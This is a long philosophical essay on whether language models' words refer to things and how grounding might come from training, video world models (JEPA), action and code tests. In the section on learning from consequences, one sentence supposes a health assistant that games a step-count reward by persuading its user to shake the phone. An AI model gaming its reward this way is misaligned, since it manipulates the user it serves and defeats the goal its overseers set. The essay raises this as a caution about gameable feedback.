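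If a word's history were enough by itself to make it refer, even very simple programs could refer to real things. A program that counts which words follow which in Jane Austen's novels sometimes outputs "Bath", a word people have long used to refer to the city. Yet the program contains only a table of word counts. Some externalists may accept that its "Bath" refers to the city. Anyone who finds this hard to believe needs a theory that also considers what happens inside the system.

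### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer such a theory, which they take from work on how brain states come to be about things. It is called teleosemantics, from the Greek word for a purpose. On their version, an internal state R represents a condition F if

1. R carries information about F, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect, and
2. evolution, learning or training kept R because it carried this information, which the system uses.

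Smoke meets part of the first requirement because it carries information about the fire that causes it. But every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke, unlike a representation, can't be mistaken. In an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. In an optical illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, they also respond where no edge is drawn. This response is an error because the neurons' function is to detect edges.

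The second condition explains how a state can be "for" something without a designer or an interpreter. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept our ancestors alive, which is why we have hearts. Similarly, natural selection kept the edge neurons because they responded to real edges often enough to be useful. Learning can give states functions in the same way within one lifetime.

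These conditions are easy to meet. In a comment on a Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary PID controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, so that they guide successful behaviour. The conditions then seem to imply that the oven refers to heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept something close to this, because they don't think reference requires understanding, just as a neuron that detects edges doesn't understand them. Critics who expected reference to distinguish minds from machines will think the theory is about something else.

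Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. People write about the world, so their text carries information about it, even in its word order. For example, "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists three events in the order they happened. Models are connected to the world through what people write, but most people also know about enriched uranium only through others, and they can still talk about it.

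### Where the function could come from

The second condition is harder to meet because a language model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and its predictions are judged against more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further function that predicting tokens serves, such as describing things accurately. They find three possible sources for such a function.

Their main argument relies on preference tuning, a stage after pretraining in which developers train the model on judgements about which of two answers is better. In their simplified example, judges choose whichever answer is more truthful, and the developers use a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, it reduces the quantity

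−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the answer the judge preferred and y₋ the one she rejected. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ the probability it gave before tuning, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If an internal state helps to produce truthful answers because it carries information about Peru, training strengthens it for that reason, and the state meets both conditions. The state can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes about Peru, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

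Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that tuning, a relatively minor stage of training, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining supplies nearly all of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are different, so tuning may add little to what a model can do and still add a standard by which its states count as right or wrong.

They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. The same fact can be worded in many ways. If a body of text expresses 1,000 facts in 10,000 ways each, a network could either memorise ten million sentences or represent the 1,000 facts and learn how people phrase things. The second method takes far fewer weights, so training should favour states that track the facts. They expect this only in limited domains, with board games as the clearest case.

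The third source is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did this when Patel and Pavlick gave it colour names paired with amounts of red, green and blue, a task whose right answers depend on what the colours look like. Some research suggests that processing such a prompt can work like a short training run, although the network's weights don't change. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a function acquired this way disappears once the model has finished.

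This third argument seems the weakest. If the examples in the prompt paired every colour with the wrong numbers, a good in-context learner would continue the wrong pattern. Its states would then have the function of fitting the examples, and they would be about colours only when whoever wrote the prompt had paired them with the right numbers.

### Truth or likely text?

The same doubt applies to pretraining, which rewards a network for predicting a false belief wherever most writers repeat it. If a state makes the network output the truth in those texts, training will weaken that state unless it improves predictions of other texts enough to offset the errors.

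Independent errors are less of a problem than shared ones. Suppose ten of a thousand reports of a football match get the score wrong, each in a different way. These mistakes have no common pattern to learn, so a network does best by representing the actual score. We could say that training kept this representation because it carried information about the match, or because it carried information about what reporters write.

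This is Fodor's problem of the dog and the badly lit horse again. Philosophers often discuss it using a frog, which snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves. In most ponds these things are flies. The frog's brain state could be about flies or about small dark moving things, since the two nearly always went together while frogs were evolving. A common answer is that it is about flies, because only the flies fed the frogs. The same reasoning suggests that a pretrained model's states are about the text rather than the match. The match helped lower the loss only by affecting what reporters wrote, and the loss would have fallen just as far if the reporters had all invented the same match.

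Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about a state's exact content misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. On that approach, "it tracks the score" may be the better description if it explains why the state also helps with reports by journalists the network has never read. But the claim then depends on how useful the description is, and many people who ask whether a word refers want more than that.

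Preference tuning doesn't fully escape the problem either. The formula above has no term for truth, so truth affects tuning only through the judge's choice of y₊. If the judges believe that the Great Wall is visible from space, tuning selects for that belief. If they go by general impression, it selects for answers that sound right. The argument that tuning connects a model's states to the world is stronger when judges look up the answers, and strongest when no opinion is involved, as when developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests. The connection therefore depends on how developers checked the answers, which varies by subject.

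### What Othello-GPT's board is about

Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT as their example of reference from pretraining. One of the network's states stands for "E6 is mine". The first condition holds because this state varies with who owns E6. A program generated the random training games, and it had to track the position to choose legal moves, so positions caused the moves in the data. The second condition also holds. Training kept the state because information about E6 helped the network predict legal moves, and the editing experiments show that the network uses it.

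It is less obvious what the state refers to. Suppose two people play on a wooden board, and one of them forgets to flip the disc on E6. A correct list of their moves now implies one colour for E6 while the disc shows the other, and the network will represent the implied colour. That is correct by the standard of its training, which never rewarded it for matching a disc that someone forgot to flip. So the state doesn't refer to the physical board or discs. The best candidate is the position in the game, which is abstract in the way that a legal debt is. Players can get the position wrong, and a computer can store it.

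The evidence that the network's words refer to the board position, and not only to the set of legal next moves, is good for the copy trained on random games. It is weaker for the championship copy, which failed every test of whether it treats identical boards alike. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on Othello tends to treat two boards alike when they allow the same moves. If the network represented only those moves, "mine" would be just our name for a step in predicting the next token. The editing experiments are evidence against this, because changing one disc altered the predicted moves as the rules require, even on boards that legal play can't produce.

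However, Othello can't settle whether training on prediction selects for internal states that track the world or only for states that track the text. The moves and the rules fix the position completely, so a network that is right about everything in the text can't be wrong about the position. But text can be wrong about a patient's ammonia level, because a doctor can write "normal" when it is high. Othello-GPT has an internal state that clearly has a function, but it tells us little about states that would have to represent something the text can be wrong about.

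The network also divides up the board differently from people, into "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", matching no human concept. If so, a model's word "Lima" might refer to the city because of how people have used the word, while the internal state that produced it is about something slightly different.

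### Two identical files

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of making reference depend on history. If an untrained network's weights were set at random and happened to match a trained chatbot's exactly, this "Swamp LLM" would give the same answers as the chatbot. But no training selected its states for anything, so on their view none of its states refers, and no objective standard makes its answers right or wrong. A little training would start to give those states functions.

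Because the two models behave identically, no test of their answers could reveal which one refers. This is an objection to the theory for anyone who thinks reference should affect what a system can do. Its defenders can reply that a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. The theory would face a more serious problem with ordinary models if preference tuning strengthened only states that track what judges like, with no separate contribution from states that track the facts. Researchers could test this by tuning a model with judges who share a known false belief, then checking which internal states changed.

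### Borrowing the grounding, or denying the problem

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé think that models bypass the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one, she consults reliable human sources and interprets them. On the other, she prompts a model and interprets its output. If h is her situation, P<sub>human</sub>(h) is the set of claims the first route can give her and P<sub>AI</sub>(h) the set she takes from the model, then the model's answer is sound when

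P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h)

They define a hallucination as any claim that breaks this condition. A guess that no source supports is therefore a hallucination even if it turns out to be true. The definition doesn't cover errors that the model shares with reliable human sources.

In Floridi and his colleagues' diagram, an arrow for experience links people directly to the world, but the model has no such arrow. The user turns the model's output into a claim about the world. This is a good description of how people use chatbots, but the diagram can't by itself prove that the model's states aren't about anything, because it leaves out any link between those states and the world from the start. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the model's link to the world depends on people, but they deny that this makes the link borrowed, since our own link to uranium depends on people too. Floridi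 and his colleagues' view would lose much of its appeal if a model's states tracked a feature of the world that no writer had noticed and later measurements confirmed it, because nobody could have grounded that feature for the model in advance.

Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that language models have a grounding problem. He traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language. Those symbols would need something to give them meaning, but he argues that words in a public language already get their meaning from the norms for using them. Similarly, we accept that a chess bishop moves diagonally without asking what connects it to the world. On his view, the grounding problem would arise for language models only if we assumed that they too have an inner language, or relied on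 a doubtful theory of meaning.

Gubelmann's position would be harder to hold if researchers found that models do work with language-like inner symbols. Even if the English word "Lima" needs no grounding, we can still ask whether the model's vector for it carries information about Lima, and whether training kept the vector for that reason. These questions don't depend on the theory he rejects. He would also need to explain why a model's regular use of a word counts as following a norm, since following a norm usually means being answerable to it.

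### Reading as a channel, and reference as a profile

Animals can perceive their surroundings through light, sound and airborne chemicals because these carry information that the right kind of receiver can use. In *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Yetman (2025) argues that text also carries enough information about the world to play this role, and that recent language models are the right kind of receiver. He concludes that a system can ground its symbols with text as its only input, but he doesn't claim that models therefore perceive.

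We can see a distant star by light that may be a thousand years old, so the age of text doesn't set it apart from perception. A bigger difference is that text passes through people's beliefs, so unlike starlight it can describe things that never existed, such as Sherlock Holmes. Anything that learns from text therefore has to distinguish information that comes from real things from what people made up. If a model's states responded in the same way to ten independent witnesses of a flood and to ten copies of one rumour, that would count against Yetman. If the states still tracked the flood when the wording changed, and the copies affected them less than the independent reports did, that would support him.

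Rhee objects to the idea, common to most of these theories, that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and come back to it later in the conversation, since we can't look inside her head for such a link. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the descriptions, memories, feelings, inferences and social uses behind these abilities. People build their profiles partly from perception and experience. He argues that a model can have only a derived profile, which training produces by converting patterns in human language into patterns across the model's weights and internal states.

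This fills a gap that Mandelkern and Linzen leave, because a chain of use doesn't explain how a model selects the right Paris. But a profile can't replace the chain. Many people's profile of Peano fits Dedekind better, yet they still refer to Peano when they use his name. Rhee therefore keeps the chain and uses the profile to explain how reference guides what a speaker or a model does. That raises the question of whether the profile is part of reference or only part of using a name well.

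His claim about models can at least be tested. If a model has a profile of the Golden Gate Bridge, its answers about the bridge should draw on connected states. Researchers could edit the model so that it places the bridge in Seattle, then ask it about the nearest airport, the water underneath and the likely weather. If only its answer about the city changed, the model would have separate associations with the bridge's name, not a profile of the bridge.

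## Does grounding require senses, a body or action?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory allows a model to refer to lemons without having seen or touched one. People who doubt this often say that language models have no contact with the world, which can mean three different things. Harnad thinks words are grounded only in a system that can act on the things they refer to. LeCun thinks models have to learn how the world changes from video and similar data. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton think models have to learn from the consequences of their own actions. A system could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the other two.

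### Learning which peaches are ripe

Harnad's requirement comes from his account of how people learn categories. A child who wants a ripe peach squeezes a few, bites one and sometimes finds that it isn't ripe. Over time she learns which features separate ripe peaches from hard ones, so that she can do the right thing with each. Harnad calls this direct grounding. He thinks that once she has the category, she can very easily learn that people call it "ripe". She can then use that word, along with other grounded words, to learn new words from definitions.

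Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human being. T2 tests only conversation. In T3, a robot must also match what people can do with the things they talk about. He thinks grounding requires the abilities tested in T3, and that a camera alone wouldn't be enough, because a system must be able to act on things, "not just receive inputs from them and name them".

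T3 is a very high standard for grounding a single word. A packing robot that learned through trial and error to sort peaches by squeezing them would have learned in much the same way as the child, though it couldn't peel a peach or hold a conversation. Harnad's account of category learning suggests that the robot's category of ripe peaches is grounded, but his insistence on T3 suggests that it isn't.

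It is also unclear how much movement contributes to grounding. A system with a camera and no arm could also get corrective feedback, by guessing whether each peach is ripe and then watching someone bite it. If it learned to identify ripe peaches as reliably as the robot, movement would not be necessary for learning the category, and Harnad would have to argue that movement is necessary for the category to mean anything.

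### Predicting what happens next

LeCun's claim is about learning, not about what makes words meaningful. According to Dina, he accepts that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but denies that they will lead to real intelligence. He compares the data that a child and a chatbot receive, and also makes a technical argument about how a model should learn from the senses.

AMI Labs, the company he co-founded, makes this argument on its website. Training a network to predict its data has worked extremely well for language, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact ripples on a pond. The company therefore wants models to learn abstract representations that leave out such details, and to predict those representations instead of the picture itself.

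LeCun's design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A small example comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote at New York University. One part of the network, the encoder, turns a video frame into a short vector z<sub>t</sub>. A second part, the predictor, takes that vector and an action, and predicts the vector for the next frame, ẑ<sub>t+1</sub>. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the real next vector:

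‖ẑ<sub>t+1</sub> − z<sub>t+1</sub>‖²

A second term in the loss keeps the vectors spread out. Without it, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by mapping every frame to the same vector.

To plan, a program encodes a picture of the goal as z<sub>g</sub> and uses the predictor to try out sequences of actions, searching for the one whose predicted final vector is closest to z<sub>g</sub>. It carries out the first few actions, then looks at the scene again and plans again. According to *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), LeCun made this kind of planning the core of the research programme he published in 2022.

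### What the programme has produced

LeWorldModel has only about 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Probes could read physical quantities from its vectors, and Maes and colleagues report that it reliably detected physically implausible events.

When AMI Labs launched in March 2026, it had raised $1.03 billion but had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from the company, followed in October. It stacks several JEPAs, and each level predicts further ahead than the one below, in its own representation. The states a level predicts become goals for the level below.

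In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. It succeeded 18% of the time with a single level and 73% with three. The lowest level represented both the robot's location and the position of its legs, while the higher levels kept the location but lost most of the detail about the legs. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body crosses the maze, so nobody could predict their position far ahead, and representing it would be of little use at a higher level. We would expect this from LeCun's argument about unpredictable detail.

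The higher levels discarded very little when everything in the data changed at similar speeds, as in the tasks of moving objects. On a task of pushing a block into place, the three-level model did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level properly. All four planning environments were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also used videos of real robots, but only to compare the model's plans with recordings.

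Related systems have controlled real robots. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then move objects with a robot arm that had supplied none of the training data, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), although it took about 16 seconds to plan each action. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes models of this type with up to 8 billion weights, trained on about 2.87 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot.

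Routes that start by going the wrong way are particularly hard to plan. To move a cup, a gripper must first go down to it, which can look like moving away from the goal. The French Tech Journal (2026) reports that adding a second, longer-range level of planning raised a real robot arm's success at picking up and placing objects from 0 to 70%.

These systems show that a network can learn useful dynamics without language, which is part of LeCun's claim. He also claims that language models can't learn such dynamics, but a maze-running robot is not evidence for that. The systems are also narrow, and the maze model, like AlphaZero with chess, learned little that applies outside its maze.

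### Learning from consequences

Silver, who helped build AlphaZero, and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system trained on human writing can't get far beyond what people already know, and that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience. They take game-playing programs as the model for such systems. They also discuss AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more, using a program that checks each step.

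If AlphaZero plays a bad move, it may lose the game, and training then makes that move less likely. A language model in pretraining predicts the next word of a document that is already written. If it predicts "normal" where a doctor wrote "elevated", the rest of the report stays the same, so the model gets no feedback on what would have followed from its own choice. The same is true of Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of completed games. Of the game-trained networks, only those that played for themselves had feedback on the consequences of their moves.

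Silver and Sutton usually use "grounded" to describe a reward. Someone who bakes a cake, eats it and says whether it was good provides a grounded reward, because they are reporting what happened, whereas an expert who rates the recipe by reading it is predicting the result. A health assistant could similarly learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

Such measurements can be gamed. An assistant rewarded for steps recorded by a phone might earn the most by persuading its user to shake the phone instead of walking. Feedback can also be slow. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but a system that proposes treatments for back pain might wait months for each result.

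The requirements come apart when we apply them to actual systems:

| System | Acts on physical things | Learned dynamics from sensor data | Learned from the results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model after pretraining | No | No | No |
| Model pretrained on text and video | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes, in chess |
| Robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 | Yes | Yes | No, it learned from recordings |
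| Text-only model trained on whether its code works | No | No | Yes, in software |

None of these systems comes close to Harnad's T3. Researchers can also combine the approaches. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaJEPA* that world models usually stop learning before anyone uses them, so their plans can fail when conditions change. Their version of a JEPA keeps adjusting while it acts. LeCun is a co-author, so he evidently sees learning from video as compatible with learning from action.

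### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept much of the case for grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. They define embodiment as being present somewhere in physical space, and grounding as symbols getting consistent values from something outside the symbols. A program that manages files could be grounded in this sense, because whether a file exists doesn't depend on what anyone writes about it.

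They define intelligence as having four abilities, and argue that none of them needs a body:

- Motivation requires a way to tell better states from worse ones. This takes grounding, because the relations between symbols don't make any state better than another.
- Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, as language models demonstrate.
- Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, which a program can do in a digital environment.
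- Learning from experience requires feedback on which results were good. Programs that mastered chess and Go had such feedback.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is an imaginary language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It can write code, store notes, sell its services and see which ones earn money. A cooperative human passes identity checks for it but contributes no ideas. They argue that the model could do many complex tasks as well as that person could.

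Ma and Narayanan's argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. They concede that a system may need a body to develop physical intuition, but argue that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. Someone who thinks intelligence includes physical intuition, such as knowing how a full bucket will swing, can accept all their other steps and still reject the conclusion. Ma and Narayanan also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

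Harnad would point out that the imaginary agent in their example starts with a language model, which learned from people who have bodies. The example might show that an agent can do without a body of its own, but not that intelligence could have developed if nobody had ever had one.

### Does training on images improve answers in text?

If text lacks something that the senses supply, adding pictures or video to a model's training might improve its performance on text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University tested this by training models from random weights. They trained one on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data.

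Adding video without captions made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, but adding pictures with captions made it slightly worse. The researchers blame the captions, which are written in a different style from most web pages. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every model trained on a mixture did slightly worse than the one trained on text alone.

These results measure average loss, which reveals little about a model's knowledge. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tests knowledge more directly, with 11 sets of questions about common sense, science and general knowledge. The researchers kept the text fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of pictures with descriptions. The models' scores fell slightly, probably again because of the style of the descriptions.

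Another experiment in the same paper makes small improvements in text prediction look even less like knowledge of the world. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of text and visual data, and compared them with a model that received only the text. In this table, a negative number means better text prediction:

| Visual data | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
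| Random visual noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Real photographs | +0.075 |

A plain blue rectangle helped more than photographs did, even though it contains no information about bananas or gravity. Similarly, random symbols prepared networks for control tasks better than Wikipedia did. The researchers think photographs do harm because learning to produce them takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use for text. If so, the harm might shrink in much larger models. The video result conflicts with the one from Tong and colleagues, though both effects are tiny.

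The benefit of language for vision was much clearer than the reverse. With the amount of visual data fixed, adding text improved models' answers to every type of question about pictures, especially questions that required general knowledge or reading.

This evidence suggests that images do little to improve how a model of this size performs on ordinary text tests. But those tests mostly cover things that people write down, so a fairer test of LeCun's claim would include questions about what people leave out, such as which of two oddly shaped objects would fall over first.

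Adding images doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. Xie and Alanwar gave six models conflicting pictures and text. The models generally shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as far as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

### One word, several connections

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also tested whether a model that learns a word in one task can use it in another. The researchers generated simple scenes of coloured shapes and trained models to both describe and draw such scenes. They then removed one concept, such as yellow, from one of the two tasks.

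A model that had learned to recognise yellow objects but had never drawn one couldn't draw one on request, and a model that had only drawn them couldn't answer questions about them. Learning about size, number or position transferred in one direction, from describing scenes to drawing them. Models that had learned one of these concepts by describing scenes were somewhat better at using it in drawings than models that had never been trained on it.

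Practice at drawing did help models learn to answer questions. Given a little training on questions about yellow, models that had drawn yellow objects improved faster than models that had never been trained on the colour. The same was true of the other colours and shapes in this test. Practice at describing did almost nothing to speed up learning to draw colours.

This is a problem for the view that connecting a word to pictures is a single step that either has or hasn't happened. It also gives Harnad some support, since the model learned more from making something than it could express at first. That support is limited because drawing a yellow cube on a screen is very different from picking one up.

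### Learning words from little text

Pictures may matter more when text is scarce. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas trained language models on different amounts of text, with and without images. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost exclusively when the models had little text. Richer information from the surrounding words sometimes cancelled the benefit.

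In another 2024 study, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. The network learned to match many common words to pictures of the right objects. So a learner can connect some words to things with very little data, if the words are spoken while the things are in view.

These studies suggest that text and images can partly replace each other. A child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so she may need to see the dog when someone says "dog". A model trained on millions of documents that mention dogs gains less from a photograph. This would explain why images help small learners and barely affect large ones, but the explanation applies only to knowledge that text contains.

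Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, think that the order of learning matters too. Children build complex concepts on simple ones, while developers train multimodal models on data in random order. The authors suspect that this prevents deep understanding. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that learning from text and images together worked better than learning from one and then the other. This is some evidence against teaching in stages, although the stages were different kinds of data rather than simple ideas followed by hard ones.

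### Does language help robots?

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually build one from a model that has already learned from text and images. In 2023, Google DeepMind found that a version of its RT-2 model trained on robot data alone did far worse than versions that started from such a model. But the robot-only version lacked the earlier training on both text and images, so the comparison couldn't show how much language contributed.

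Tong and colleagues separated the two in a navigation task. Their models received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. A planner used the predictions to choose a route. Adding uncaptioned video to the navigation data helped most, even compared with doubling the navigation data. Adding plain text also helped, though less.

This fits LeCun's view that models learn about physical change better from video than from text, but it is evidence against the idea that they learn nothing useful for movement from text. We can't tell from this whether the text gave the models facts about rooms and roads or only general ways of processing a sequence.

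Yilun Du thinks language contains "little direct information about how the physical world behaves". The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes how his group at Harvard trained a robot model on internet video, using it as a source of knowledge about both the physical world and tasks.

If Du is right, the two kinds of pretraining should lead to different failures. A robot built on a language model should do fairly well with an unfamiliar object described in the model's training text, such as a whisk, but badly with an unfamiliar movement, such as whisking. A robot built on video should have less trouble with the movement. A proper test would need two robots that differ only in their pretraining, since a larger model or more robot data could also explain a better score.

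A robot that has words, a camera and an arm doesn't necessarily connect them. Xie and Alanwar trained robot policies in two kinds of scene. In one, several tasks shared the same layout, so the robot needed the instruction to know which task to do, and it did the right one 97% of the time. In the other, each layout always went with the same task during training. When the researchers then changed the instruction, the robot followed it 0% of the time and relied on the layout instead.

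The policy had not needed the instruction during training because it was redundant. A different policy, π0.5, followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same tests and completed neither task in 42%. A robot with a policy like the first one might pick up a lemon every time someone says "pick up the lemon", and still pick it up when someone says "pick up the cup". Its success with the lemon instruction would be no evidence that it had connected "lemon" to lemons. Testing for that connection requires changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

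### Code, tools and tests

A language model without a robot body can still act. It can run a program, search a database or edit a file, and get a result that no author wrote in advance. Developers can also train it on such results.

Pretraining makes programs that people have already written more probable. Training on outcomes instead raises the average reward for programs the model writes itself:

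Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y | x) R(x, y)

Here x is a request for a program, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the program y given x. The reward R is 1 if y passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A model that passes on 2 of 10 attempts has an average reward of 0.2, and training makes attempts like those two more likely.

Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates the number of days in February of a given year. Many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year, but 1900 wasn't one. If most programs on the internet made this mistake, pretraining would reward the model for repeating it, but a program with the mistake would fail a test that checks for 28 days in February 1900.

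However, someone had to write "28" in the test. If she had made the same mistake, training would have reinforced it. Other results, such as whether a program finishes within a second, depend less on anyone's beliefs.

Silver and Sutton think this kind of training provides what pretraining lacks, at least for software. Using a tool without further training provides less, because the model's weights stay the same. A model that searches for tomorrow's weather can use the answer in that conversation, but it will have to search again next time.

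LeCun's objection remains mostly unanswered. A failed test doesn't show a model how water moves or what happens when a cup is dropped. A model could learn a lot of physics by running simulations, but only the physics that programmers had put into them.

Harnad's view is harder to apply. A coding agent can create, open and delete files, and it gets an error message when it treats a folder as a file. It learns by trial and error, with corrective feedback, to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. The agent has no sensorimotor contact with files, but neither do people, who know them only through a screen. If the word "file" can be grounded for a person, it is hard to explain why it can't be grounded for the agent, unless the person's word depends on other words that she grounded by handling physical objects.

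The same agent could order lemons from a shop for a customer, who then complains that limes arrived. It would have acted on lemons, through other people, and learned that something had gone wrong. But it would have learned this from a sentence, and a customer who couldn't tell lemons from limes could have sent the same complaint about a correct delivery.
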